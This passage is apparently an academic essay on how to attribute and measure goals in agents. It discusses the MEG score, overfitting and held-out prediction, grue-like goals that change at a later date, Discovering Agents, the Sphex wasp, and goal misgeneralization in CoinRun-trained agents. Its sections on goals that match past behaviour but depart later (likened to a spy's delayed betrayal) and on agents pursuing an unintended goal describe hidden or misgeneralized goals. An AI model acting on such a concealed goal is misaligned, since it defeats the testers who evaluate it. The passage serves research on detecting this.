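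*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proves a theorem about goals that are steps towards other goals. If a mouse can affect its hunger only by getting cheese, its MEG for hunger can't be higher than its MEG for cheese. To see why, we can assign each outcome for the cheese the average utility of the hunger that follows from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under the new function as under the old one, so any prediction we can derive from the mouse's wish to avoid hunger also follows from a suitable desire concerning cheese. The paper concludes, encouragingly, that we needn't look far into the future to detect a goal, since an agent that is optimizing for next week will also appear to be optimizing for tomorrow. The drawback is that, in such cases, the ultimate goal can never have a higher MEG than the step that leads to it.

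### No cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard challenge MEG with several variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as pursuing anything outside its influence. They know that MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

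MEG is measured in nats, so a tie at zero means that ascribing the goal doesn't help us predict any of these mice. The reply would work if MEG instead ranked each system against the best possible score for the goal. The objection does point to a real gap. A hungry mouse might search an empty grid because it falsely believes there is cheese in it, and the desire for cheese would then explain its route. MEG calculates expected utility from the real environment, so that desire can't raise the mouse's score. We can partly fix this by scoring the mouse across many grids. If nine grids in ten contain cheese and the mouse can't tell which, searching is a good policy in all of them, and its search of the empty one also counts as evidence of the goal.

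In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem about goals a system can't affect covers this case, because the mouse's moves lead to different states, even though those states have the same utility. As stated, the theorem applies only when no arrows lead from the decision to the goal, but its proof uses only the fact that every policy has the same expected utility. Every policy also has the same expected utility here, so the mouse scores zero for ending up in the black hole. It could still score above zero for the different goal of getting there quickly.

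*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) handles such cases similarly. It measures intention by where a policy's chance of reaching a goal falls between the lowest and highest chances any policy could have. For the black hole, the lowest and highest are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. The paper holds that there isn't enough evidence of intention when an agent's actions have little effect on the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves regard their first group of problems as technical and easy to fix.

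They consider how specifically to describe a goal a deeper problem. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or only to stave off hunger. MEG can distinguish two such goals if they lead to different behaviour somewhere in the environment. Suppose half the trials offer bread instead of cheese, and the mouse always goes to whichever is there. The desire for food predicts every move and scores 0.69. The desire for cheese predicts nothing about the bread trials, so it scores half as much, 0.35. If we offer only cheese, both score 0.69.

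No experiment could test every distinction that Rajcic and Søgaard might raise. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only if the observer sees everything and can design the environments, and the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. If any of these conditions isn't met, the observer will be left with a set of goals that score equally well. That limits how precisely we can describe the mouse's goal, but we can still establish that the mouse is pursuing food of some kind.

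Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe what the other does, so each one's decision depends on the other's. This creates a loop in the diagram, so we can no longer calculate the probabilities by multiplying the tables together. Game theory can handle such loops by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse would gain by changing its policy alone, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

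*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) explains that such loops arise when each agent's best policy depends on the other's. The loops concern how the mice choose their policies. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) shows that once every agent has a policy, the result is an ordinary network without loops. If the mice respond to each other's moves, each responds to an earlier move, so we can give every move its own place in the diagram.

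MEG starts with the policies that the systems already have, so to score one mouse we can treat the other as part of its environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. This works even for bluffing. If the second mouse follows the first, moving away from the cheese may improve the first mouse's chances of getting it later, and the desire for cheese then predicts the detour. But this method can't tell us how either mouse would behave if the other changed its policy. For that, we may need the calculation that takes a lot of compute.

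### What remains of the objectivity problem

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that scores like MEG are objective, but they don't reject them. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind such measures and to study goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many interacting agents. They also warn that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find it. This claim is too strong for a fixed goal, since the mouse in the empty grid scores zero whatever it does. It is closer to the truth when the observer can freely choose the target and the list of options, as the lectern example shows.

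The score also depends on which inputs we use to predict behaviour. Suppose our original mouse always follows its nose, but finds the cheese only 80% of the time because its sense of smell is wrong the other 20%. It scores 0.19 if we model its moves as a response to where the cheese is, but 0.69 if we model them as a response to what it smells, because it always does the best it can with the information it has. The first score reflects both the mouse's senses and its aims, while the second separates them. In this example, modelling the mouse as responding to smell therefore answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that measures of this kind confuse having a goal with being able to reach it.

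A choice between models of error is harder to justify. Abel and colleagues list maximum entropy among the outside principles that researchers use to narrow down the possible goals. For a mouse with two options, the principle makes no difference, because the mouse can make only one mistake. But in CliffWorld, the slightly random agent scores 2.4 nats under MEG and would score about 28 under a model in which all mistakes are equally likely. The principle probably accounts for most of that gap. Both models assume the same goal, so we can test which one better predicts the agent's next moves and keep that one.

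## Why fitting past behaviour is not enough

We can choose between two models of an agent's mistakes by checking which one better predicts what the agent does next. The same check works for goals, and it matters more for them because an observer who already knows what a system did has far more freedom to invent goals than to model mistakes.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. We have a record of twenty moves and think the robot is taking a parcel to the loading bay, because that goal correctly predicts eighteen of them. Someone determined to attribute a different goal to the robot could contrive one in at least three ways.

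A listing target turns the record itself into a goal by assigning 1 to every history that begins with the twenty recorded moves and 0 to all others. An indifferent target assigns the same value to every outcome. A departing target matches a plain goal so far but differs from it later. For example, the robot may want to take parcels to the loading bay until the end of the year and to the canteen after that.

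The robot has scored perfectly on the listing and indifferent targets, and exactly as well on the departing target as on the plain goal, so its past moves can't exclude any of these targets. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* says that contrived utility functions of this sort "overfit" a policy's behaviour, and mentions a penalty on complicated utility functions as one remedy. The penalty works against the listing target, which is long. But the indifferent target is about as simple as a target can be, so a penalty on complexity alone would favour it.

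### Why a list saves nothing

With A possible actions at each of T steps, there are A^T possible records. A family of targets that can single out every record needs A^T different names, which must average about T × log₂ A bits. The record itself takes the same number of bits, so turning it into a target only moves the information from the record to the name.

The robot has four possible moves at each step, so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible records of twenty moves. It takes 40 bits to specify one record, and also 40 bits to specify a target that lists its moves. A few targets could have shorter names, but we would have to assign those names before seeing the moves, as with the names of Dennett's frames.

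Plain goals form a much smaller family. If the warehouse has 1,000 possible destinations, naming one takes 10 bits, not counting the map and route-finding method that all destinations share. If each destination has one best move at every step, the whole family can perfectly match at most 1,000 records, or about one in a billion of the possible records. A good match would therefore be unlikely if the robot were moving at random.

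Many contrived goals are only partly lists of moves. Suppose an observer starts with the loading bay as the robot's goal, then accounts for one move that doesn't fit by adding that the robot wanted to go left at move 17. Specifying which of the 20 moves is the exception takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and specifying which of the other three possible moves the robot made takes log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, for a total of 5.9 bits.

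The alternative is to treat move 17 as a mistake. If the robot makes the predicted move 90% of the time and each of the others a thirtieth of the time, recording a mistake takes log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, and recording a correctly predicted move takes 0.15. The added desire therefore saves about 4.8 bits, which is less than it takes to state. "It keeps away from the freezer" might be worth adding if it explained four detours, since it would save about 19 bits and probably take fewer to state.

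### Twenty new moves

We now watch the robot make twenty more moves, which played no part in choosing any of the targets. The listing target gives us no information about them, because every history that begins with the recorded moves has a value of 1, however it continues. All four options are therefore equally good at each step, and each new move takes 2 bits to record, or 40 bits in all.

The goal of reaching the loading bay predicts each move with 90% accuracy. The average number of bits per move is

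0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 30 = 0.63

which comes to about 12.5 bits for twenty moves. The difference of 27.5 bits means that the plain goal gives the new moves about 180 million times the probability that the listing target does.

To use the listing target to predict the next twenty moves, an observer would have to add them to the list before they happen, picking the one correct sequence out of 1.1 trillion possible ones.

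The indifferent target leaves the new moves at 40 bits, as it did the old ones, because it predicts no better than random guessing. No behaviour could count against it. Dennett makes a similar complaint about astrological prophecies so vague that believers can take almost anything as confirmation.

Goals can be empty in this way to different degrees. If a target rules out one of the four moves at each step but doesn't distinguish between the other three, encoding the robot's moves takes about 1.6 bits each, or about 32 bits for twenty moves, provided the robot never makes the excluded move. A vague goal therefore scores better than an empty one, but much worse than a definite one.

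| Target | Bits to state the target | Bits for the first 20 moves | Bits for the next 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bay | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Listing the record | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Indifferent | Almost 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Loading bay, then canteen | 28.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 until the end of the year |

Definite predictions can do worse than guessing, a risk that the indifferent target avoids. If we say that the robot will make the predicted move 90% of the time, it has to do so at least thirteen times out of twenty for the moves to take fewer bits than guessing, which takes 40. With twelve correct predictions, the moves take 41 bits.

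### Whether predicting is better than fitting

Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates the data its author used to build it, and predicts data its author did not use. They disagree about whether predicted data support a theory more strongly. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell and Peirce among those who thought they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a nineteenth-century dispute between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by chance, while Mill thought such successes "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar".

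Mill had a point. The robot's moves and the statement "it is going to the loading bay" are the same whether someone made the statement before or after the moves, so it's hard to see why the timing should matter.

Maher's thought experiment seems to show that a hypothesis deserves more trust if it predicted the evidence than if it was fitted to the evidence afterwards. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the apparently random results, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person predicts all hundred results in advance, including heads on the last toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both now have the same hypothesis and the same evidence for it, but we would trust only the second person about the last toss.

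Maher's explanation is that the second person probably has a reliable method. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. Even if we had thought only one person in a trillion trillion could foresee coin tosses, the odds that this person can would now be about 630,000 to 1. The first person's recital shows only a good memory. The listing target is like that recital, since anyone with the record can produce it.

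The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Marc Lange changed one detail of the example. Suppose the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people predict tails for the hundredth. We now trust them about equally, even though one predicted the first 99 tosses and the other only watched them.

Lange attributes the difference in the original case to our suspicion that the recited series was an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which evidence for one is no evidence for the others. An example is "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." A listing target is an arbitrary conjunction of twenty desires, one for each move. By contrast, each step the robot takes towards the loading bay gives us more reason to expect the next.

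This suggests that the date of a hypothesis is only indirect evidence of a problem we can sometimes check for directly. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) identify that problem as fitting noise. They tentatively propose that accommodating data is a bad method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against it.

Their example has two scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building hers. It doesn't matter who predicted what if both propose the same theory, or if the theories differ but we can calculate how well each balances fit against simplicity. Penny's success is extra evidence only if we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, because it then suggests she didn't overfit.

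### How surplus desires harm prediction

To calculate that balance, Hitchcock and Sober use a result by the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, had already brought into the philosophy of science. A model here is a family of hypotheses with k adjustable parameters, which are numbers that the theorist sets to fit the data. Its score is

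ln P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Akaike proved that this estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source. So we can penalise extra parameters without valuing simplicity for its own sake.

The stock trader from the first section shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose we explain a year of the trader's orders with twelve monthly whims, each with an adjustable strength, when the trader actually has none. On average, fitting the whims improves the description of that year by about 6 nats, because they absorb some of the noise. Using them to predict a second year of equal length makes its description about 6 nats worse, because the noise is different. The fit to the first year therefore overstates our predictive accuracy for the second by about 12 nats, or one nat per whim.

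These averages hold only when there are many more observations than parameters. A listing target has a separate parameter for every move, so we can't rely on Akaike's formula to score it. We can still use the counting argument, which doesn't require many more observations than parameters.

Neither argument implies that fitted data provide no support for a hypothesis, though some philosophers have held that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Deborah Mayo. If we calculate a class's average test score from a list of the students' scores, our hypothesis about the average comes entirely from the data, yet it could hardly have better support.

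John Worrall's account of physics is closer to what happens with goals. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of light and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits, but only by assuming that light is a wave. Using the pattern this way doesn't support that assumption, which needs evidence of its own.

We assume the robot has some destination and use its early moves to infer which one. Each move takes 1.37 fewer bits to record if we know the destination, so it takes about seven moves to offset the 10 bits needed to name one of a thousand destinations. The other thirteen moves save about 18 bits, which is evidence that the robot is going somewhere in particular. An observer can thus use the same twenty moves to find a goal and to support it, as long as they subtract the bits needed to pick that goal from the possible ones.

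### What holding data back adds

If we can penalise a goal for the number of alternatives, we might not need new moves at all. An observer who gives every candidate goal a weight before seeing any behaviour can score the whole record at once. By the rules of probability, the number of bits it takes is

−log₂ P(all 40 moves) = −log₂ P(first 20) − log₂ P(next 20 | first 20)

The last term is the held-out score. We can split the other term in the same way, until the total is a sum of the scores of forty forecasts, each based only on the moves before it. A penalised score on all the data therefore includes the held-out test. If we kept only the last term, we would lose the evidence in the first twenty moves about whether the robot has a destination.

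For an ideal observer of this kind, holding data back adds nothing. But real observers seldom write down every goal they might consider, and often don't know how many they have tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many aspects of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

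The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose the robot moves at random, and an observer tries a million arbitrary targets, each of which has a one-in-four chance of predicting any given move. Three or four of them should predict at least fifteen of the twenty moves. If the observer reports only one that predicted exactly fifteen, the moves seem to take 24 bits to describe instead of 40, even though the robot has no goal.

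Anyone who knew about the other targets would add 20 bits for picking out one in a million, bringing the total to 44 bits, so the goal would save nothing. Even if we don't know that the observer searched through other targets, we can detect the mistake by waiting for twenty more moves. The target will probably predict only about five of them, and if the observer still claims 75% accuracy, encoding all twenty will take about 56 bits.

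Held-out prediction also removes any advantage from giving the listing target a short name, because the next twenty moves still take 40 bits to encode. The held-out score depends only on the probabilities the observer assigns to the moves, so we don't need to find the shortest way to state the goal.

These advantages disappear if the observer repeatedly uses the same held-out moves. Someone who tries a million targets on those moves and keeps the one that matches them best has fitted them too.

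Held-out prediction thus rules out the listing target and the indifferent target without our having to judge which goals are natural or simple, but the departing target easily passes this test.

### A goal that changes at the end of the year

"The loading bay until the end of the year, then the canteen" makes definite predictions about where the robot will go in March and in January, so it is neither empty nor a list. The robot could refute it at any time by going somewhere else. Someone could also have proposed it before the robot's first move, and it would then have predicted every move rather than accommodated any, so a rule that favours prediction can't exclude it.

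Until the end of the year, every move has the same probability under the departing target as under the plain goal, so even a million moves wouldn't change the odds between them. In January, a single move can be strong evidence. When the best move differs between the two goals and the robot makes the one that leads to the loading bay, that move has a probability of 0.9 under the plain goal and 1/30 under the departing target. This shifts the odds by 27 to 1 in favour of the plain goal, and two such moves shift them by 729 to 1.

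But this refutes only a target that departs in January. Others depart in February or in ten years. Every finite test ends at some date, and infinitely many targets depart after it.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for all reasoning from experience in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain time and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Before that time, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds not examined by then are blue.

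Goodman argued that the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" does not make "green" simpler. He introduced "bleen", which swaps the two colours. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" mentions a time: a thing is green if someone examines it before that time and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

We can do the same with the robot's goal. Let "the bayteen" mean the loading bay until the end of the year and the canteen afterwards, and let "the canbay" mean the reverse. In this language, the departing target is "take parcels to the bayteen", while the plain goal becomes "take parcels to the bayteen until the end of the year, then to the canbay".

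In information theory, changing the language of description usually matters little. If we can define the words of each language in the other using c bits, translating a description adds at most c bits to its length. When two hypotheses differ in fit, enough data will outweigh those c bits. But the plain goal and the departing target fit equally well until the end of the year, so until then the data can't outweigh even a one-bit preference that comes from the language.

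Akaike's formula doesn't help either. It penalises adjustable parameters, but a goal that switches to a fixed new destination on a fixed date has only one, the robot's error rate, and so does a goal that never changes. The two therefore get the same score. The formula also estimates success on new data from the same source, which isn't much use if the disagreement is about what will happen when conditions change.

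### Where the preference comes from

The counting argument limits what a language can do. Fewer than 2,048 targets can have names of ten bits or fewer, so no language can give every departing target a short name. An observer who spreads a total weight of 1 over infinitely many targets must likewise give nearly all of them very little weight.

Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that the robot's goal is permanent and that it will change at some move. If it will change, we give a change at move d a probability of 1/(d(d + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first move, 1/6 for the second and so on. If a change would show at once, the odds for a permanent goal are n + 1 to 1 after n moves without a change. That is 21 to 1 after twenty moves, and 1,000 to 1 after 999.

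Another observer could put all the weight for a changing goal on a change at move one million. Both hypotheses would then predict the same first 999,999 moves, so the odds would still be even after them. A third might use the changing-goal model of Orseau and colleagues, in which an agent that has kept its goal for twenty moves has only a 51% chance of keeping it for the next twenty. These observers disagree because they started with different preferences among targets, not because any of them made a mistake in arithmetic.

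Goodman's solution was to prefer the categories that people have successfully used in the past. Goodman (1984) holds that a valid inductive inference requires "right categorization" as well as the proper formal relations between statements. On this view, we may project "green" rather than "grue" because only "green" has a long history of being projected.

Dennett shows a similar preference when he demands a special story behind any bizarre desire, though he doesn't discuss grue. The loading bay needs little explanation in a warehouse, but to justify adding the canteen, we would want to know who had arranged the change and why.

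Such a story can appeal to facts that the record of moves leaves out. A robot that changes destination at the end of the year needs some way to tell the date, and calling its destination "the bayteen" doesn't give it one. If the robot has a clock, setting the clock forward might make it change destination during the test. Facts like these can justify preferring the plain goal, although a follower of Goodman could ask for a reason to trust them too.

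The preference against goals that depart from past behaviour shouldn't be so strong that no evidence could overturn it. A spy who serves loyally for ten years before the first betrayal has such a goal. The years of loyal service can't reveal it, but a letter from the recruiter might.

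## Testing a goal by changing the conditions

The claim that the lectern in Dennett's lecture room wants to stay put passes every held-out test as long as nobody moves the lectern. An observer who doubts the claim has to push the lectern instead of waiting.

Pushing the lectern puts it in novel conditions, which differ in kind from those in which we observed it. If the lectern wanted to stay where it was, we would expect it to resist or to come back afterwards. Instead it slides a metre, stops when we stop pushing, and remains in its new place. Friction opposes the push, but it would equally oppose a push back. Suppose a lectern with this desire would return within a day nine times in ten, while an ordinary heavy object would stay where we left it 99 times in a hundred. If the lectern stays in its new place after one push, the odds shift against the desire by a factor of about 10. If it does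 so after each of three pushes, they shift by a factor of nearly 1,000.

A ball at the bottom of a bowl does better on this test. If we push it up the side in any direction, it rolls back, overshoots a little and settles at the bottom again. We could have predicted this from "it wants to be at the bottom", even for directions we had never tried. But "it rolls downhill until friction stops it" is just as short and gives the same predictions, which is the only reason we don't attribute a desire to the ball.

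Changing the conditions rules out goals that lead to false predictions, like the lectern's, but to rule out the ball's goal we still need a rival description. Pushing the lectern also helps us compare rival descriptions, because "it wants to stay here" and "it is heavy" lead to the same predictions until we move it.

We also need to decide how large a disturbance the system should be able to overcome. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint points out that a ball returns to the centre of a valley from anywhere inside it, but rolls somewhere else if it starts outside. He holds that even a very robust optimizing system has such a limit. A commuter who wants to get home will find a way round a closed road but perhaps not across a flood, and failing to cross the flood wouldn't show that the commuter lacked that goal.

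### Changing what an action leads to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as any plug, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

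They argue that the method in *Agents and Devices* could wrongly classify this rock as an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does. This objection seems too harsh, since "it stays where it is" is a very short device description. It is stronger against a comparison with random guessing, such as MEG, which scores behaviour only under the measured conditions.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It has to choose left or right without seeing the cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it aimed with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it aims right, it can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. The total probability is

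0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it aims left, the probability is 0.30. We can change the ice, the cheese's usual location, or both, and work out what a mouse that wants the cheese should do.

| Chance of ending up where it aims | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it aims right | Success if it aims left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
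| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse with a habit of going right looks perfect in the original conditions but fails as soon as we move the cheese. A mouse that follows the rule "aim for the side where the cheese usually is" copes with that change. But it fails when the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it aimed for, because it then has to aim away from the cheese to reach it. To distinguish a goal from a simple rule, we need a condition in which the two lead to different actions, and an obvious change, such as moving the cheese, may not be enough.

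Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding decisions and goals by experiment, without knowing in advance which variables they are. In their mouse example, the variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism that determines its value: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the cheese's usual location, respectively. The experimenter holds all but two of the six fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. Repeating this for every pair shows that the mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese's location.

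To learn why the mouse responds to the ice and the cheese's location, the experimenter breaks the links between causes and effects. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. Now suppose the experimenter restores the original setup, but carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. The mouse stops adjusting to the cheese's location, so it must have been adjusting because of what its choice would bring about. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is no later link to break to test whether the cheese is a means to something else. The experimenter therefore labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

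This takes a great deal of control. The mouse has to know about every change, for example by learning from repeated trials, because a mouse that hasn't noticed a change behaves the same as one that doesn't care about it. Strictly speaking, measuring the rule it settles on would take infinitely many trials. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. The proof that the labels are correct also assumes that the mouse always makes the best choice and never switches between equally good choices without a reason. Even if each of the six things had only two settings, checking every combination could take 192 experiments, each with many trials.

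The result also depends on which variables the experimenter lists. If the list omits whether the mouse gets the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects that someone has to label the mechanisms by hand, and that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, even for systems that are somewhat goal-directed.

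Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained with rewards, because the policy is fixed after training and would adapt only if the program were retrained.

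Dennett's chess computer could fail for the same reason. If we secretly changed the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins, a program with the old rules built in would keep trying to checkmate its opponent. But in an ordinary game, an opponent could still use the goal of winning to predict its moves. For prediction, then, adaptation is better treated as evidence of how widely a goal is useful than as a requirement for every goal.

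### A wasp that keeps checking her burrow

A digger wasp called *Sphex* catches a cricket, paralyses it with her sting and brings it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check that all is well, comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In a version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

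A wasp with the goal of getting the cricket into a safe burrow would ordinarily act the same way as one following a fixed routine in which arriving at the entrance triggers a visit inside. The predictions differ when someone moves the cricket. We would expect a wasp with the goal to drag the cricket in, because she has just checked the burrow and seems to have no reason to check it again, whereas the routine would lead her to make another visit. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

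Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, whose 1879 results were much less consistent. Fabre saw one wasp repeat the routine forty times, but wasps of the same species in another colony soon began taking the cricket straight in, some after two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested an American species and found that their wasp stopped making the extra visit after four to seven repeats. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although a book in his references described it immediately after Fabre's.

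The biologist Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic version, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times, each time to a different place around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and took the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

We can use these figures to judge how strongly forty repeats support a fixed routine. If we leave out the nine wasps that neither finished nor broke the routine, and assume that each of the others had the same chance of breaking it every time, that chance is about 4%. At that rate, one wasp in five would still repeat the visit forty times in a row, even though every wasp could stop. Fabre's species may have differed from Brockmann's, but a long run of repeats is weaker evidence of a fixed routine than it seems.

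The prediction we drew from the goal is also questionable. Brockmann thinks the repeated visits are almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some of them go inside to turn round, so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Parasites may be another reason to look again. If skipping the visit is risky or difficult, a wasp that wants food in her burrow may well repeat it. We can't tell whether behaviour counts against a goal until we know what an agent with that goal and that body ought to do.

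Changing the amount of food already in a wasp's nest gave a clearer result. A wasp that Keijzer calls *Ammophila adriaansei* feeds her young over several days, and visits the nest without prey before bringing more. In work published in 1941, the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his wife gave these wasps plaster nests so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted how much food they brought to what they had found on that visit, and the effect lasted into the next day. But when the experimenters moved a caterpillar from the entrance, the same species repeated its routine up to twenty times. The goal of feeding the young therefore helps predict how much food the wasp will bring, while the routine better predicts how she will get it into the nest.

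### An agent that ran past the coin

Something similar happened in an early, much-cited experiment on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error guided by rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. A program generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few, but in training the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end.

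After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in new conditions the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

Predicting the agent's behaviour on held-out levels could not have shown whether it wanted the coin or wanted to reach the end, as long as the coin was at the end of each level. Its behaviour would have fit both goals equally well, even on 100,000 new levels. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

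We still need a rival description to interpret what an agent does after the conditions change. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved. A program that moves right at random, sometimes jumping, and ignores the coin got it in 55.50% of levels by running into it. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than any pursuit of the coin.

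"It wants to reach the end" is ambiguous, because the agent might be heading for the wall there or just going as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. If the agent wanted to be at the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. An agent that did this only 97% of the time would have about a 1 in 32 chance of doing it 114 times in a row.

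After repeating the same test 114 times, we can be very sure how the agent behaves at walls, but we still don't know what it would do in a level where it has to take a few steps left before it can go further right. An agent trying to get as far right as possible should take those steps, while one with a mere habit of moving right would get stuck.

In a small grid, the researchers also calculated the agent-versus-device odds from *Agents and Devices*, treating every open square as a possible goal. When they moved the target and the policy went to the target's old location, the odds were millions to one in favour of an agent. When they instead moved the starting point, a policy that had memorized a single path got stuck, and the odds were about 14 to 1 in favour of a device. The researchers can therefore use the method to distinguish a wrong goal from a lost ability, but they warn that the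 calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The goal an agent learns depends on how often its training separates the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them wherever they were placed.

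In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied smaller proportions of training levels in which two goals lead to different behavior. In one of their mazes, a mouse usually finds cheese in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner and ignored the cheese unless about 10% of the levels put the cheese elsewhere. A maze with keys and chests had a similar threshold, while 1% was enough in a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. They point out that if only 1% of levels separate reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 1% of the possible reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change.

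The proposed remedy is to keep choosing training levels where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner maze, this produced mice that went to the cheese even when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the original levels. But the remedy depends on a good estimate of the best possible score. In the maze with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

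The same reasoning applies to testing a finished agent. If two possible goals lead to different actions in 1% of levels, a random sample of 100 levels has a 63% chance of including at least one such level. If the actions differ in only one level in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.1%. The tester should work out where the actions would differ and build those levels rather than sample at random.

### Four explanations for a failed prediction

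When the agent ran past the coin, "it wants the coin" gave a false prediction. There are several ways to explain why:

| Explanation | What it would mean in CoinRun | A condition that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | The agent has a habit of moving right | A level where it must first go left |
| A different goal | It wants to get as far right as possible | A wall it can pass through |
| A false belief | It wants the coin and thinks it is always by the wall | The same wall, with no coin there |
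| Limited ability | It wants the coin but can't recognise it away from a wall | A coin beside a wall in the middle of the level |

None of these is absurd. Dennett asks for a history behind every false belief, and an agent that has always found the coin by the wall has such a history. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

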